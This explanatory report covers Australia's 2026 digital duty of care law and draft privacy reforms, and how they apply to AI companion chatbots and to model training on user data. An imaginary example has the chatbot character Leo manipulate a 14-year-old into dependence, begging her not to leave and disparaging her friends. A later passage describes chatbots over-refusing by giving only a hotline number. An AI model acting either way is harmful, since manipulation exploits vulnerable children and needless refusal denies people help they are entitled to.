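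The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure for emotional use. Pew surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, and 12 per cent said they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The two surveys are compatible, because trying a chatbot character for fun is more common than turning to one for comfort. Twelve per cent is still a lot of children, about three in a class of 25.

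Neither survey shows that AI companions replace friends. In the Common Sense survey, 80 per cent of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. Lonely teenagers may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, and a single survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

An experiment with adults addresses part of that problem. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants chose how long to chat, so this result is still a correlation, and it is weak evidence about 14-year-olds.

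The evidence justifies requiring companies to look for dependence and to avoid encouraging it. It is too weak to show that companions generally harm children, but the amendment does not depend on that claim. The amendment still allows a chatbot that helps an anxious teenager practise a difficult conversation.

### A companion chatbot and a 14-year-old

Suppose a company runs an app in which users talk to characters that remember them. Mia, who is 14, chats with a character called Leo most nights until one in the morning. Leo says he loves her. When she says goodnight, he often asks her not to leave, because the company found that this kept people talking. (The app and the girl are imaginary.)

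The company must begin by assessing the risks in writing. The assessment should identify under-18s as people who may be affected, even if the terms of use limit the service to adults, because the company ought to know that teenagers lie about their age. It should list dependence, sexual conversation and encouragement of self-harm as separate risks, since they have different causes. The causes of dependence include Leo's memory, declarations of love and pleas at bedtime.

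Next, the company has to judge how likely and how severe the harm is. It could use its own data on how many accounts probably belong to children, how many are used to chat after midnight, and how often characters object when users leave. If it finds that a tenth of young users chat for more than three hours a day, it does not need to prove that the app made them lonely before it acts.

The bedtime pleas are the easiest to fix. Removing them would take almost no work and Mia gets no benefit from them, so the company would find it hard to call the change impracticable. It could also stop characters from presenting themselves as romantic partners to under-18s, and have Leo encourage Mia to see her friends. To apply such rules only to children, it needs a way to estimate users' ages, known as age assurance. The bill that reached the Senate had provisions on this, and the committee considered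 their effect on privacy and on access to lawful services. A company that did not want to check ages could make the safer version the default for everybody.

The duty does not seem to require the company to ban Mia from the app, erase Leo's memory of her dog's name, or have employees read all her messages. Reading her messages might prevent some harm, but a reasonable person could find the loss of privacy grossly disproportionate.

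Finally, the company has to record why it expects the changes to work, then check whether they do. It might find that the pleas have stopped but Leo's messages have turned sulky, since the model learned its manner from a lot of romantic fiction. The company would then need to update the assessment, as it would before giving Leo a voice.

### The option to turn off recommended feeds

The bill that Parliament passed also requires platforms to let users turn off the algorithms that choose what they see, according to So. The September draft instead let the minister require particular services to offer "user empowerment tools", such as control over recommended content. Any feed needs some software to put posts in order, so in practice users will be able to turn off recommendations based on what a service knows about them.

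For AI services, this choice matters most where AI supplies the contents of a feed. Someone using an app full of AI-generated videos could stop it from learning which ones keep them watching. The choice may mean very little for a companion chatbot, because the draft defines a recommender as something that can "select material" using information linked to an account, whereas a chatbot writes its replies. Mia could switch off a list of suggested characters, but Leo would probably still remember what she told him, so her protection would have to come from the rest of the duty.

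The option lets adults choose whether to turn recommendations off, while the September draft would require social media companies to turn them off for under-16s, whatever the child wants.

### How Britain and the European Union compare

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is the most similar law. It also requires companies to assess risks and act on them, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces it. For adults, it deals mainly with illegal content, whereas the Australian government sets its own list, which may include some lawful material. The British Act was also designed for search engines and services where users see each other's content, so as passed it could miss a companion chatbot that talks privately to one user and does not search the web. The British government promised in February 2026 to close that gap. Australia's broader definition of an online service makes a similar gap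 less likely.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires its toughest risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission has put ChatGPT in that group, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. A companion app with 100,000 users would not need such an assessment in the EU but could need one in Australia. The EU law already requires very large platforms to offer recommendations not based on profiling the user.

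On the other hand, EU law covers more kinds of harm, requiring the largest services to consider risks to elections, media freedom and fundamental rights. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the Australian duty is unlikely to reach those subjects in practice, because its idea of a safe environment is about harmful content and conduct. This is despite the draft's broad wording, which would require companies to identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks". A chatbot that misled thousands of voters about a candidate would concern European regulators more directly than the eSafety Commissioner.

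The EU may soon also do more to protect children who use chatbots. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports on a proposed KIDS Act that would set age limits and safety-by-design rules for online services, including AI chatbots.

### What happens to the existing codes

Australia already has rules for AI companions. In September 2025, the eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes on material unsuitable for children, and the codes covering AI companions took effect in March 2026. They require chatbot providers to keep children away from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, using age checks where the risk is high. The codes address what a chatbot talks about but do not deal directly with emotional dependence, so a character that avoids those subjects could comply and still beg a child to stay online.

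The September draft would repeal all the industry codes and standards made under the Online Safety Act's online content scheme, and the government's non-binding Basic Online Safety Expectations. It would also repeal the 2024 code on AI-enabled search. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) confirms that the new duty was to replace these measures. The repeal would take effect on the same day as the duty, so the codes would continue to protect children until then.

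Replacing the codes with a general duty would leave more to judgement and argument, because a code can tell a company fairly precisely what to do. The draft allows the Commissioner to publish guidelines to assist companies, but these would not be binding. Binding detail could come from the Commissioner's requirements for risk assessments or from the minister's power to specify user tools. Until the Commissioner or the minister provides that detail, the makers of companion chatbots would have a wider duty than under the codes and less certainty about how to meet it.

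## How will the digital duty of care be enforced, and what are the objections to it?

The eSafety Commissioner will be the main enforcer of the digital duty of care and can ask a court to fine companies that breach it. People harmed by a breach will also be able to sue the company. The government's original bill had a much lower maximum fine for the largest companies and no right to sue. The government agreed to both changes in a deal with the Greens, a minor party, the day before the bill passed.

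### How the bill became law

Michelle Rowland, then Minister for Communications, committed the government to a duty of care in November 2024. According to UTS, she was responding to Delia Rickard's review of the Online Safety Act, which recommended that online services take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The government presented the duty as a companion to its planned minimum age of 16 for social media.

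Progress was slow for the next year and a half. The government consulted on a model for the duty between November 2025 and January 2026, and in June it told a Senate committee that it would introduce a bill "as soon as possible". The public then had two weeks, from 8 to 22 September 2026, to comment on the draft text. The notice inviting comments, the Australian Government's *Exposure Draft—Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), limited each response to five pages, which is short for a draft of about 70 pages. The department kept the individual responses private, but the government later released a summary of the main themes.

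The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 October with 23 amendments (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). In the Senate, the government needed another party's support because the Coalition, the opposition alliance of the Liberal and National parties, was against the bill. The Greens had enough votes and asked for a right to sue. More than 80 community organisations and academics had also asked for this right in an open letter, according to The Point's *Australians should be able to sue platforms over online harm* (2026).

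A Senate committee reported on the bill on 20 November, and the government and the Greens announced their deal on 24 November. The next day, the Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House agreed to the final version by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The committee had finished its work before the deal, so it could not examine the agreed wording of the right to sue, which lawyers will probably argue about more than any other part of the law.

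### What the eSafety Commissioner can do

Under the September draft, the Commissioner can demand a company's written risk assessment without first suspecting a breach. Such demands will probably be the most common form of enforcement. The Commissioner could ask ten makers of companion chatbots for their assessments, compare them, and question any company whose assessment did not cover self-harm. It would be easiest to act against a company that had no assessment.

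If a company does not cooperate, the mildest step the Commissioner can take under the Online Safety Act is to issue a formal warning. The Commissioner can also issue an infringement notice, which is a fixed fine that a company can pay to avoid going to court, or accept an enforceable undertaking, which is a promise that a court can enforce. In serious cases, the Commissioner can ask a court for a civil penalty or an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it).

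The largest fines are civil penalties, so a judge has to approve them, and nobody can go to prison for a civil breach. The Commissioner must prove the breach, and the company can defend itself by showing that it did what was reasonably practicable.

### The maximum fine

The government first proposed a maximum fine of A$109.2 million. The deal with the Greens introduced a maximum of 5% of a company's global revenue. Reports differ slightly on how the two figures relate. Stan gives the maximum as A$109 million "or up to 5%" of global revenue, as does Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). ABC News describes an increase from A$109 million to 5%, which could mean that the percentage replaced the fixed amount.

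The larger of the two amounts probably applies. If 5% of revenue had replaced the fixed amount of A$109.2 million, the maximum would have fallen for every company with revenue below A$2.184 billion. The Greens were asking for tougher penalties, so they are unlikely to have wanted that.

| Global revenue | 5% of revenue | Maximum fine if the larger amount applies |
|---|---|---|
| A$20 million | A$1 million | A$109.2 million |
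| A$2.184 billion | A$109.2 million | A$109.2 million |
| A$10 billion | A$500 million | A$500 million |
| A$200 billion | A$10 billion | A$10 billion |

The difference matters most to small AI companies. A companion app with A$20 million in revenue would face a maximum fine of more than A$100 million under one reading and only A$1 million under the other. A large AI company could owe a fine based on revenue even in a year when it made a loss.

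The maximum fine for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could be about A$10 billion, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026). Sarah Hanson-Young, who negotiated for the Greens, spoke of "tens of billions of dollars". At 5% of revenue, even a A$20 billion fine would require revenue of A$400 billion, so her figure could apply to only a few companies in the world.

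Actual fines are likely to be much smaller than the maximum. Communications minister Anika Wells said that 5% lies between Canada's 3% and the European Union's 6%, and that European courts tend to impose only part of the maximum. But a high maximum still gives a very large company more reason to comply, since it might treat a fine of A$109 million as a business expense. The higher figure would "strengthen deterrence for very large platforms", Aashish Srivastava of Monash University said in a media release quoted by So.

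### How a person could sue

Until now, people harmed by an online service have mostly had to rely on the regulator or on older law, such as negligence. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, pointed out in a media release that So quotes that the original version of the duty had no dedicated right to compensation. The new private right of action lets people sue for breach of the duty itself and, according to Information Age, covers AI services as well as social media.

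Public accounts of the right give only an outline. If it works like other claims for breach of a legal duty, a claim would have these steps:

1. **Who can sue.** Individuals and groups can bring claims. Group claims are useful when each person has lost too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit. A parent or guardian would normally act for a child.
2. **The breach.** The claimant has to show that the service owed the duty and did not do what was reasonably practicable.
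3. **The harm.** The claimant needs evidence of an injury, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Being upset by a chatbot may not be enough.
4. **The link.** The claimant must show that the breach caused the harm. LawFuel's *Australians could soon be able to sue social media giants* (2026) describes the right as covering harm linked to a platform's "design and operation".
5. **The remedy.** A successful claimant could receive damages, which is money to compensate for the harm.

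The time limit for claims is less clear. In Australia, people commonly have three years to bring a personal injury claim from when they could have known they had one, often with more time for children, but that limit may not apply here. The September draft requires companies to keep risk assessments for six years, so the main evidence should survive for at least that long.

Suppose Mia, the imaginary 14-year-old from the previous section, becomes severely depressed after a year of late-night chats with Leo. Her lawyers find one conversation in which Leo told her that her friends did not care about her. That conversation alone does not prove a breach, because the company only has to do what is reasonably practicable, and a chatbot can produce a terrible reply even when its maker has tested it thoroughly and fixed every problem it found.

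Mia's lawyers would have a stronger case if the company's records showed that testers had seen Leo discourage friendships many times, that a filter would have cost very little, and that managers rejected it because users were staying longer. In court, her lawyers could ask for the risk assessment and internal messages. The assessment would help prove the breach if it never mentioned dependence, and would help even more if it listed dependence as a serious risk and the company did nothing.

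They would still need to connect the breach to Mia's depression. The company might point out that she was unhappy before she downloaded the app, or that her parents were divorcing. Research on chatbots and loneliness is mostly correlational, so an expert witness could not easily say how much of her depression came from Leo. Messages from Leo telling her to stop taking her medication would be much better evidence than a graph of her screen time.

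This difficulty and the cost of going to court will keep many people from suing, so the law also creates an external complaints body, which Stan describes as a faster route alongside the courts. The complaints body may be more useful to most people than the right to sue, because a trial could take years and someone whose account has been taken over by a stranger making fake images wants help within days.

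A class action against Meta over alleged harm to children began in Australia in October 2026 (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*). The new right did not exist yet, so the claim has to rely on other law. In the United States, a California jury found against Meta and YouTube in March over designs that were dangerous for young people, and Meta later agreed to pay several states US$18 billion, according to Information Age. The American cases show that courts can deal with claims about a product's design, but they depended on US law and on years of evidence about social media. Companion chatbots are newer, and researchers know less about their effects.

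Private claims could also shape the duty in ways the Commissioner cannot control. A judge might decide in a single case that limiting a child's chats at night is reasonably practicable, and every other company would have to take the ruling into account. Taylor (2026), in *Digital duty of care laws*, describes the aim as giving users "greater avenues" to seek compensation. The first few judgments will largely determine how much compensation they get.

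### When the duty starts

The legislation needed Royal Assent after the House vote to become law, and on 5 December it was still unclear whether the Governor-General had signed it. The usual wait of 8 to 10 working days would put assent between 7 and 9 December 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, called it a "pending law", which was more accurate than ABC News's report that it "became law" with the House vote.

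Under the September draft, the duty begins 12 months after assent. If the Governor-General signs on 8 December 2026, for example, companies must comply from 8 December 2027. Stan also reports that the law takes effect in a year. Mia could not normally sue under the new right for anything Leo said before the duty begins, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply to it.

Under the draft, the Commissioner's new powers to have fake nude images and abuse removed begin much sooner, on the day after assent.

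### Nudify apps and fake nude images

The Australian Government's September draft allows the Commissioner to act against an app or website that is mainly designed or used to generate fake nude images.

The Commissioner's notice goes to app stores and search engines, which have 24 hours to remove the app, links to it, or advertising for it. This makes sense because the people behind a nudify app may be anonymous or in another country, while app stores and search companies are easy to find. A company that ignores a notice risks a civil penalty of 6,000 penalty units, the standard amounts federal law uses for fines, which is roughly A$10 million for a company. The company can challenge the notice in the Administrative Review Tribunal, which independently reviews government decisions.

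The test depends on an app's main purpose, so it would not cover a general image generator that produced thousands of fake nudes among millions of harmless images. The duty of care partly fills this gap by requiring the generator's maker to reduce the risk of such misuse.

Other parts of the draft would help people get abusive material taken down. At present, someone bullied online must usually complain to the service and wait 48 hours before the Commissioner can order removal. The draft shortens the wait to 24 hours and lets the Commissioner order removal without a prior complaint if the service has no working complaints system or if complaining could cause more harm. The Commissioner could also act immediately when somebody reposts material within six months of a removal notice, even if it has been cropped or edited. Search engines would have to delete links to bullying material and intimate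 images that are already subject to a removal notice.

These powers add to a 2024 federal law that makes it a crime to share sexual material showing an adult without their consent, including AI-generated deepfakes. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the offender also made the material. The offence does not apply to someone who makes a fake nude but does not share it. Police also have to identify the offender, which can take months, whereas an app store can remove an app in a day.

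### Free speech and the minister's powers

The Coalition set out its objections to the September draft in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*. Its best argument was against the communications minister's power under the draft to add new kinds of harmful material by legislative instrument, which a future minister could have used against lawful opinions. Wells confirmed in an interview that the decision "would ultimately be made by me".

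After the Senate committee's report, Labor dropped the minister's power to classify new online harms and exempted small businesses and religious organisations, according to The Queenslander. Parliament also narrowed the wording on hostility towards women. Wells said the rule was meant to protect children from material that promotes violence and harassment, and had nothing to do with disagreeing with feminism.

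These concessions address much of the Coalition's complaint. Opposition leader Angus Taylor still told Parliament on 25 November that the bill was a blank cheque for "political censorship", almost the same words he had used in September. That criticism fits the September draft better than the law that passed. The change also has a drawback for AI safety, because the government may have to ask Parliament to amend the Act if chatbots start to cause a kind of harm that nobody foresaw.

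The Coalition was also worried that companies would remove too much. A company can face a large fine for leaving up dangerous material but risks much less by deleting something harmless. The 5% maximum fine and the right to sue both strengthen this incentive. The law firm Mallesons (2026) also saw a possible "chilling effect" on free expression.

For a chatbot, removing too much usually means refusing to answer. A 16-year-old who asks what to say to a suicidal friend might get only a telephone number. The company would have reduced its own risk by failing to help when the teenager needed it. The government can reply that the duty requires only reasonable measures and covers only serious harm. But companies with cautious lawyers may read the law more strictly and still give only the telephone number. The Commissioner could help by publishing examples of good answers to difficult questions.

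The duty's effect on news is also unresolved. Wells said in one interview that the duty applied to "all online services", then that it did not apply to news websites. The Coalition wanted clear protection for journalism, but The Queenslander does not include this protection among the government's concessions.

The US ambassador, David Brat, objected that "vaguely defined 'harms'" would push companies to censor lawful speech, and that the law would burden American companies more than their competitors. American companies will probably pay much of the cost because they run many of the largest online services, although the duty does not single them out.

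The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, has criticised the Commissioner's powers. In its *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban*, Andrew Bushnell accused the government of allowing "regulatory fishing expeditions". He was discussing a separate bill to enforce the minimum age for social media, but the institute saw it as a sign of what the duty of care would bring. The Commissioner will be able to demand risk assessments from companies that have done nothing wrong. Without that power, however, the Commissioner would have to wait until somebody was hurt, and the duty is meant to allow earlier action.

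### Children's access and age checks

Google objected that under-18s could lose access to services. A company may find it cheaper to block teenagers than to build a safe version for them. A student who uses a chatbot to practise French would then lose a useful product because of risks that have little to do with her.

The duty does not require companies to exclude children, and excluding them may not protect a company very well. Australia already bans under-16s from holding accounts on major social media services, but three months after the ban began, the share of under-16s using social media had fallen by only 4.4 percentage points, according to eSafety Commissioner figures that the Coalition cited. A company that declares its chatbot adults-only will probably still have child users, so making the chatbot safer may be a better defence than excluding children in the terms of use.

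Age checks also affect adults, since the new law will require people to prove their age to see pornography, Smalley reports. According to Biometric Update, a Senate committee looking at earlier age-check rules found "deep reservations" in November 2025 about giving sensitive personal data to search and social media companies. The committee wanted to delay the minimum age for social media until June 2026, but the limit took effect in December 2025 as planned.

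The government responded in its social media minimum-age law by requiring companies to keep age-check data separate, destroy it after use, and offer an alternative to government identification, according to the Australian Labor Party's *Social media reforms to protect our kids online pass Parliament*. Penalties for keeping the data can reach A$50 million. The duty of care law also adds stronger privacy protections, Stan reports.

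Destroying the data limits the damage from a hack, but a hacker could still steal it before the company deletes it. The theft could be more harmful with chatbots, because an identity document is more useful to a blackmailer if it is stored with the person's conversations about sex or depression. A company that made the safer version of its chatbot the default could limit age checks to people who ask to unlock adult features.

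### Is the duty too narrow?

UTS academic Michael Davis thought the duty covered too little, whereas the Coalition thought it covered too much. Davis wanted a broad duty focused on how services work, as Rickard had recommended. The September draft instead defined safety through a list of harmful material and conduct, and for adults it did not cover harm from addictive design. Davis expected companies to remove the listed material and leave their systems mostly unchanged.

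Davis and the Coalition both predicted that the draft would encourage companies to delete content. The Coalition wanted to rely on existing laws, while Davis wanted companies to look harder at their algorithms and data collection, which they can change without judging anyone's speech.

The Greens' deal moved the law partway towards his position. Companies must now include addictive features in their yearly risk assessments, and The Queenslander reports that they can be fined for not protecting users from harm caused by addictive algorithms. Srivastava welcomed this because a platform's systems can themselves create foreseeable risks.

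It is less clear how much this helps adults who use companion chatbots. The features Stan mentions, endless scrolling and popularity counts, belong to social media. A lonely 45-year-old who spends every evening with an affectionate chatbot may have a problem that neither caused, and the amendment on emotional dependence protects only children. He could argue that the chatbot's affection is an addictive feature, but the company could reasonably answer that he is an adult who chose to use it and may be happier for it.

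Companies also have to consider how long the law will last, because Taylor has promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. The duty is due to start in December 2027, so the election could come before a court has decided any cases under it.

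## What would the privacy reforms change for companies that use AI?

The privacy reforms are at a much earlier stage than the digital duty of care. On 31 August 2026, six weeks after the July statement, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland released a draft bill that would replace the main rules on handling personal information. A company could no longer justify feeding people's data into an AI system just by citing its terms of use. It would have to handle the data in a way that is fair and reasonable, and the privacy regulator could disagree with the company's judgement.

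The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) is an exposure draft and is not yet legally binding. The government planned to introduce a bill before the end of 2026, according to *A new era for privacy* (2026), a guide by the law firm Allens. No record of a bill being introduced had appeared by 5 December, and the government may have changed the text since September.

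### Reform since 2022

The Privacy Act dates from 1988, before most people had heard of the internet. In late 2022, after hackers stole customer data from the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, Parliament raised the maximum penalty for a company's serious breach from about A$2 million to at least A$50 million, but left the rules companies had to follow much the same.

The Attorney-General's Department reported in 2023 after a three-year review of the Act, according to IDM's *Australia is eyeing a world-first 'fair and reasonable' test for data collection* (2026). The government accepted 106 of the review's 116 proposals, but many only "in principle". It fully agreed to 25 proposals for legislation, and the 2024 bill took up 23 of them, according to the lawyers Furse and Saunders (2024). That first round of reforms created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy and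 required companies to mention automated decisions in their privacy policies. It left the harder proposals, including the fair and reasonable test, for a second round.

### Why notice and consent fail

The Privacy Act's main rules are the 13 Australian Privacy Principles. At present, a company may collect personal information that is reasonably necessary for its functions, and it must take reasonable steps to tell people about the collection. It may use the information for the original purpose, but it needs the person's consent or an exception to use it for anything else. Companies rely most on the exception for related purposes that the person would reasonably expect.

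These rules work fairly well when a dentist takes a patient's address to send a bill, but badly when one service collects data and someone later uses it for AI. Suppose a company began storing family photos in 2018 and now wants to train an image generator on them. Its customers agreed to a privacy policy that could not have described this use, because nobody had planned it. The policy may have mentioned "improving our services", which could mean almost anything. If the company now asks for consent in a 40-page update, most customers will click "agree" to get to their photos, and the children and friends in those photos will have seen neither the policy nor the update.

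An AI system can also infer things that nobody told the company, such as a customer's illness from her shopping. Customers cannot make an informed choice about inferences they don't know about.

In the Attorney-General's portfolio media release *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), Rowland said almost four in five Australians reported having very little or no control over how others collect or use their personal information. That figure measures how people feel, not how often companies misuse data, but it suggests that privacy policies are failing to serve their main purpose.

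### The fair and reasonable test

The draft would replace the three current principles on collection, unsolicited information, and use and disclosure. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform* (2026), explains what would happen to each one.

| Subject | Present rule | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| What a company may collect | Information reasonably necessary for its functions or activities | Information that is fair, reasonable and lawful to collect |
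| Where it may get the information | From the person, unless that is unreasonable or impracticable | From any source, though the source affects whether collection is fair |
| Using information for a new purpose | Needs consent or an exception, such as a related use the person would expect | Must be fair and reasonable, with no separate consent rule |
| Information the company did not ask for | Has its own rules | Must pass the same test |

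The third row matters most for AI. A company could no longer justify an unfair use by getting customers to click "agree". But it would no longer need consent for every unexpected use, because a lack of consent would be only one of several considerations.

Under the draft, a company must consider seven factors:

1. **Reasonable expectations.** Would a reasonable person expect this use? Mentioning it in a privacy policy doesn't automatically make it expected.
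2. **The company's activities.** The use should have a clear connection to what the company does. A gym that trained a face-recognition model on its members would struggle here.
3. **Transparency.** People should be able to understand why and how the company handles their information. A long or unclear policy may not be enough.
4. **Using less data.** The company must ask whether it could manage with less information, or with information that does not identify anybody.
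5. **Genuine choice.** "Take it or leave it" terms and manipulative screen designs do not give people a genuine choice.
6. **Privacy and harm.** The company must weigh the effect on the person's privacy, and any risk of harm, against the benefits. The department thinks a significant risk is unlikely to be justified if the company gets most of the benefit.
7. **Children's interests.** If the person is a child, the child's best interests are a primary consideration.

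A company does not have to satisfy every factor, and no factor is decisive. Even a child's best interests can be outweighed, because the department allows companies to balance them against those of parents, other children, businesses and the community. A maths app could therefore use pupils' mistakes to improve its exercises, but would find it much harder to justify using their late-night messages to sell them things.

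The company first decides whether a use is fair, but the test is objective, so a sincere belief that it is fair is no defence. If a customer complains, the Information Commissioner, who heads the OAIC, can investigate and rule. In the worst cases, the Commissioner can ask a court to impose a penalty. The department wants people to complain to the company first and give it 60 days to respond.

The draft does not let people sue over a breach of the test, although the 2023 review proposed a right to sue for breaches of the Act. People could use the 2024 right to sue, but it covers only serious invasions of privacy that are intentional or reckless. The digital duty of care now includes a broader right to sue, so a chatbot user might be able to sue over a harmful conversation but not over the company's unfair use of the transcript.

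The test would not apply to some uses, including those that another law authorises and those that a company reasonably believes are necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's life. A bank that has reason to suspect fraud could often run AI monitoring under a similar exception.

The test has precedents, although IDM calls it a world first. Canadian law has long limited companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and European law also requires fairness. The Australian draft is unusual mainly because it centres its rules on collection, use and disclosure on one balancing test.

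### When a guess counts as personal information

The draft would extend the Act's protection from information "about" an identifiable person to information that "relates to" one, which is broader. Under the draft, a person can also be identifiable without a name, for example if a company can single her out by her device and habits. An advertising system that records someone only as user 48213 could therefore be handling personal information.

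The draft also makes clear that a company "collects" information when it generates or derives that information and puts it in a record. The department expressly includes AI-generated inferences, so a model's prediction that a shopper is pregnant would be personal information even if it was wrong.

Such a guess is also health information, which belongs to a more protected category called sensitive information. A company normally needs consent to collect sensitive information, but almost any data can reveal something sensitive, and the draft has to account for that. In the department's example, a business takes an order for a halal meal. The order alone is not sensitive information, but if the business later uses it to infer the customer's religion and send marketing about a festival, it is collecting sensitive information and needs consent.

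AI makes that line harder to find. A recommendation system may group thousands of pregnant women together because they behave alike, without anybody labelling the group "pregnant". Under the draft, the company would need consent if the circumstances showed that it was using the data as health information. The company could say that it saw only a numbered group, and the regulator would need technical staff to test that claim.

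Under the draft, information counts as "de-identified" only while nobody could reasonably work out who it relates to, and companies must keep checking that this remains true. Removing names may not be enough, because a chat log could still include a rare disease, a small town and a job at the local school, which together could identify the person.

### Consent, public posts and selling data

Where the draft requires consent, it sets a higher standard. Consent must be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. The department says that pre-ticked boxes, or a single click covering several uses, would probably not meet this standard.

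Companies would need consent only to collect sensitive information or trade personal information. Sensitive information would now include precise location tracking, meaning records that place someone within 500 metres over a period of time.

The draft would loosen the current consent rule through a large exception for AI developers that gather text from the web. A company could collect sensitive information without consent from a "publicly available document", which can include a social media post, even one that readers need a free account to see. If a woman wrote publicly about her cancer treatment, a developer could copy the post without asking her, provided that doing so was fair and reasonable. She might well have expected other patients to read it, but not a company to use it in a commercial model.

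"Trading" means disclosing information for money or something else of value, or for direct marketing. A meditation app would need its users' consent to sell their journals to an AI developer, and probably also to exchange them for cheaper software. A company that trains a model on its own customers' data isn't trading, because it doesn't disclose the data. The rule may therefore favour large companies that already have plenty of data over smaller rivals that need to buy it.

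An AI developer could try to avoid the rule by buying the whole meditation company, because the draft exempts information that changes hands when a business is sold. The exemption doesn't apply if getting paid for the information is a substantial purpose of the deal.

Researchers would get a separate exemption from the principles if their project had ethical approval and monitoring under the national standards. A university could use the exemption to train a diagnostic model on hospital scans, and so could a company whose project met the same conditions.

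### Deleting data that a model has learned from

The draft gives people a right to have "large digital platforms" destroy their personal information on request. A platform is large if its corporate group had revenue of at least A$500 million worldwide in the previous financial year, or if the service averaged at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia. The regulations could add others.

It must also fall into one of three categories in the Online Safety Act, one of which probably covers most chatbots. The biggest AI companies would therefore be bound, but a companion app with 50,000 users would not, even if it held intimate records.

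Deleting a conversation's influence on a trained model is much harder than deleting the conversation from a database, because training spreads what the model learns across billions of numbers. The draft excuses a platform from destroying information if, after taking reasonable steps, the platform finds that doing so is unreasonable or impracticable because it is technically impossible or infeasible. AI companies will probably rely heavily on this exception. They may also argue that the model's numbers are not personal information, which the draft does not settle.

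The exception still requires some effort from companies. A company could delete the conversation from its training files so that the next model isn't trained on it, and block the current model from repeating it. The department discusses a similar exception for requests by people to see their data, and warns companies against deliberately designing systems so that they cannot comply. If the same reasoning applies to erasure, it would count against a developer that kept no record of whose data it had trained on.

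### When one company runs AI for another

Many businesses buy AI from a supplier. An insurer, for example, might pay a software company to transcribe and summarise its phone calls. The draft would call the insurer the "controller" and the supplier the "processor". If the supplier followed the insurer's written instructions, the insurer would be responsible for most breaches. The supplier would still be directly responsible for keeping the data secure and managing personal information openly.

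The supplier would lose this protection if it used the calls to train a model for its own benefit, because it would no longer be acting for the insurer's purposes. The supplier would then have to pass the fair and reasonable test itself. If the insurer got a discount for allowing the training, it might need its customers' consent to trade their information. Businesses would have good reason to check whether their AI contracts let the supplier train models on customer data.

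The duties are split only if the Act covers both companies, so a supplier working for a small, exempt shop would have all of them.

### Faster notice of data breaches

A company would have 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner about a data breach that is likely to cause serious harm. The current law requires notice as soon as practicable. The company could send an incomplete statement and complete it later. It would also have to notify the people affected at the same time, if practicable.

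The 72-hour deadline would start when the company has reasonable grounds to *believe* that such a breach has happened. If it only suspects one, it would still have up to 30 days to investigate. A chatbot company that noticed an intruder in its systems could therefore take more than a month to report that the intruder had copied users' conversations. But the draft adds a duty to start limiting the harm as soon as practicable, even during the investigation.

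### Training a chatbot on users' conversations

Suppose a fictional chatbot company, Banksia, has three million monthly users in Australia and wants to train its next model on their conversations. One user, Daniel, has asked the chatbot for recipes, described his depression, and told it about his sister's drinking. Neither the draft nor the consultation paper gives model training as an example, so the reforms' effect on Banksia has to be inferred from the general rules.

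Under the present law, whether Banksia can train its chatbot on Daniel's conversations depends first on why it collected them. Banksia will point to its privacy policy and say that improving the chatbot was always one of its purposes. If a regulator decides that the only purpose was to answer Daniel, Banksia needs his consent or has to show that he would expect the training and that it is related to the service. Banksia could argue this for the conversations about recipes, but it would be much harder for those about depression, because a new use of health information must be *directly* related to the original purpose. Banksia might then claim that Daniel consented by continuing to use the chatbot after an update to its terms, which it could argue because the Act contains little detail on what valid consent requires.

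Under the draft, how Banksia labels its purpose matters less. Training models is clearly connected to its business, which counts in its favour. Whether people expect the training depends partly on what Banksia tells them, and a message on the chat screen does more to set that expectation than a paragraph in a policy. Banksia must consider whether it could train on fewer conversations, or on invented ones. It must also consider the harm, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text and a later model could repeat Daniel's story to someone who recognises him. The benefits are a more valuable product for Banksia and perhaps a slightly better chatbot for Daniel.

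How Banksia goes about it would probably decide the result.

| What Banksia does | Present law | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a line to its privacy policy and trains on everything | Arguable for recipes, weak for health details | Probably unlawful |
| Tells users clearly, offers an easy opt-out, removes names, and leaves out children and health details | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Sells the conversations to another AI company | Needs consent, or a related purpose that users would expect | Needs consent from everyone the information relates to |

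The draft would not require Banksia to ask permission before training on ordinary conversations (second row). The department accepts that a clear opt-out can give people a genuine choice. Some privacy advocates want an opt-in rule for AI training, which the draft does not include.

Daniel's sister is a harder case. She has never used Banksia, so she cannot opt out. Read literally, the draft would require Banksia to get her consent before even recording what Daniel typed about her health. The exception for a service that needs the information does not seem to help, because it covers only people who asked for the service. The present law has a similar problem, though its separate rules for information that a company did not ask for reduce it. Unless the government fixes this, every chatbot company will be in technical breach.

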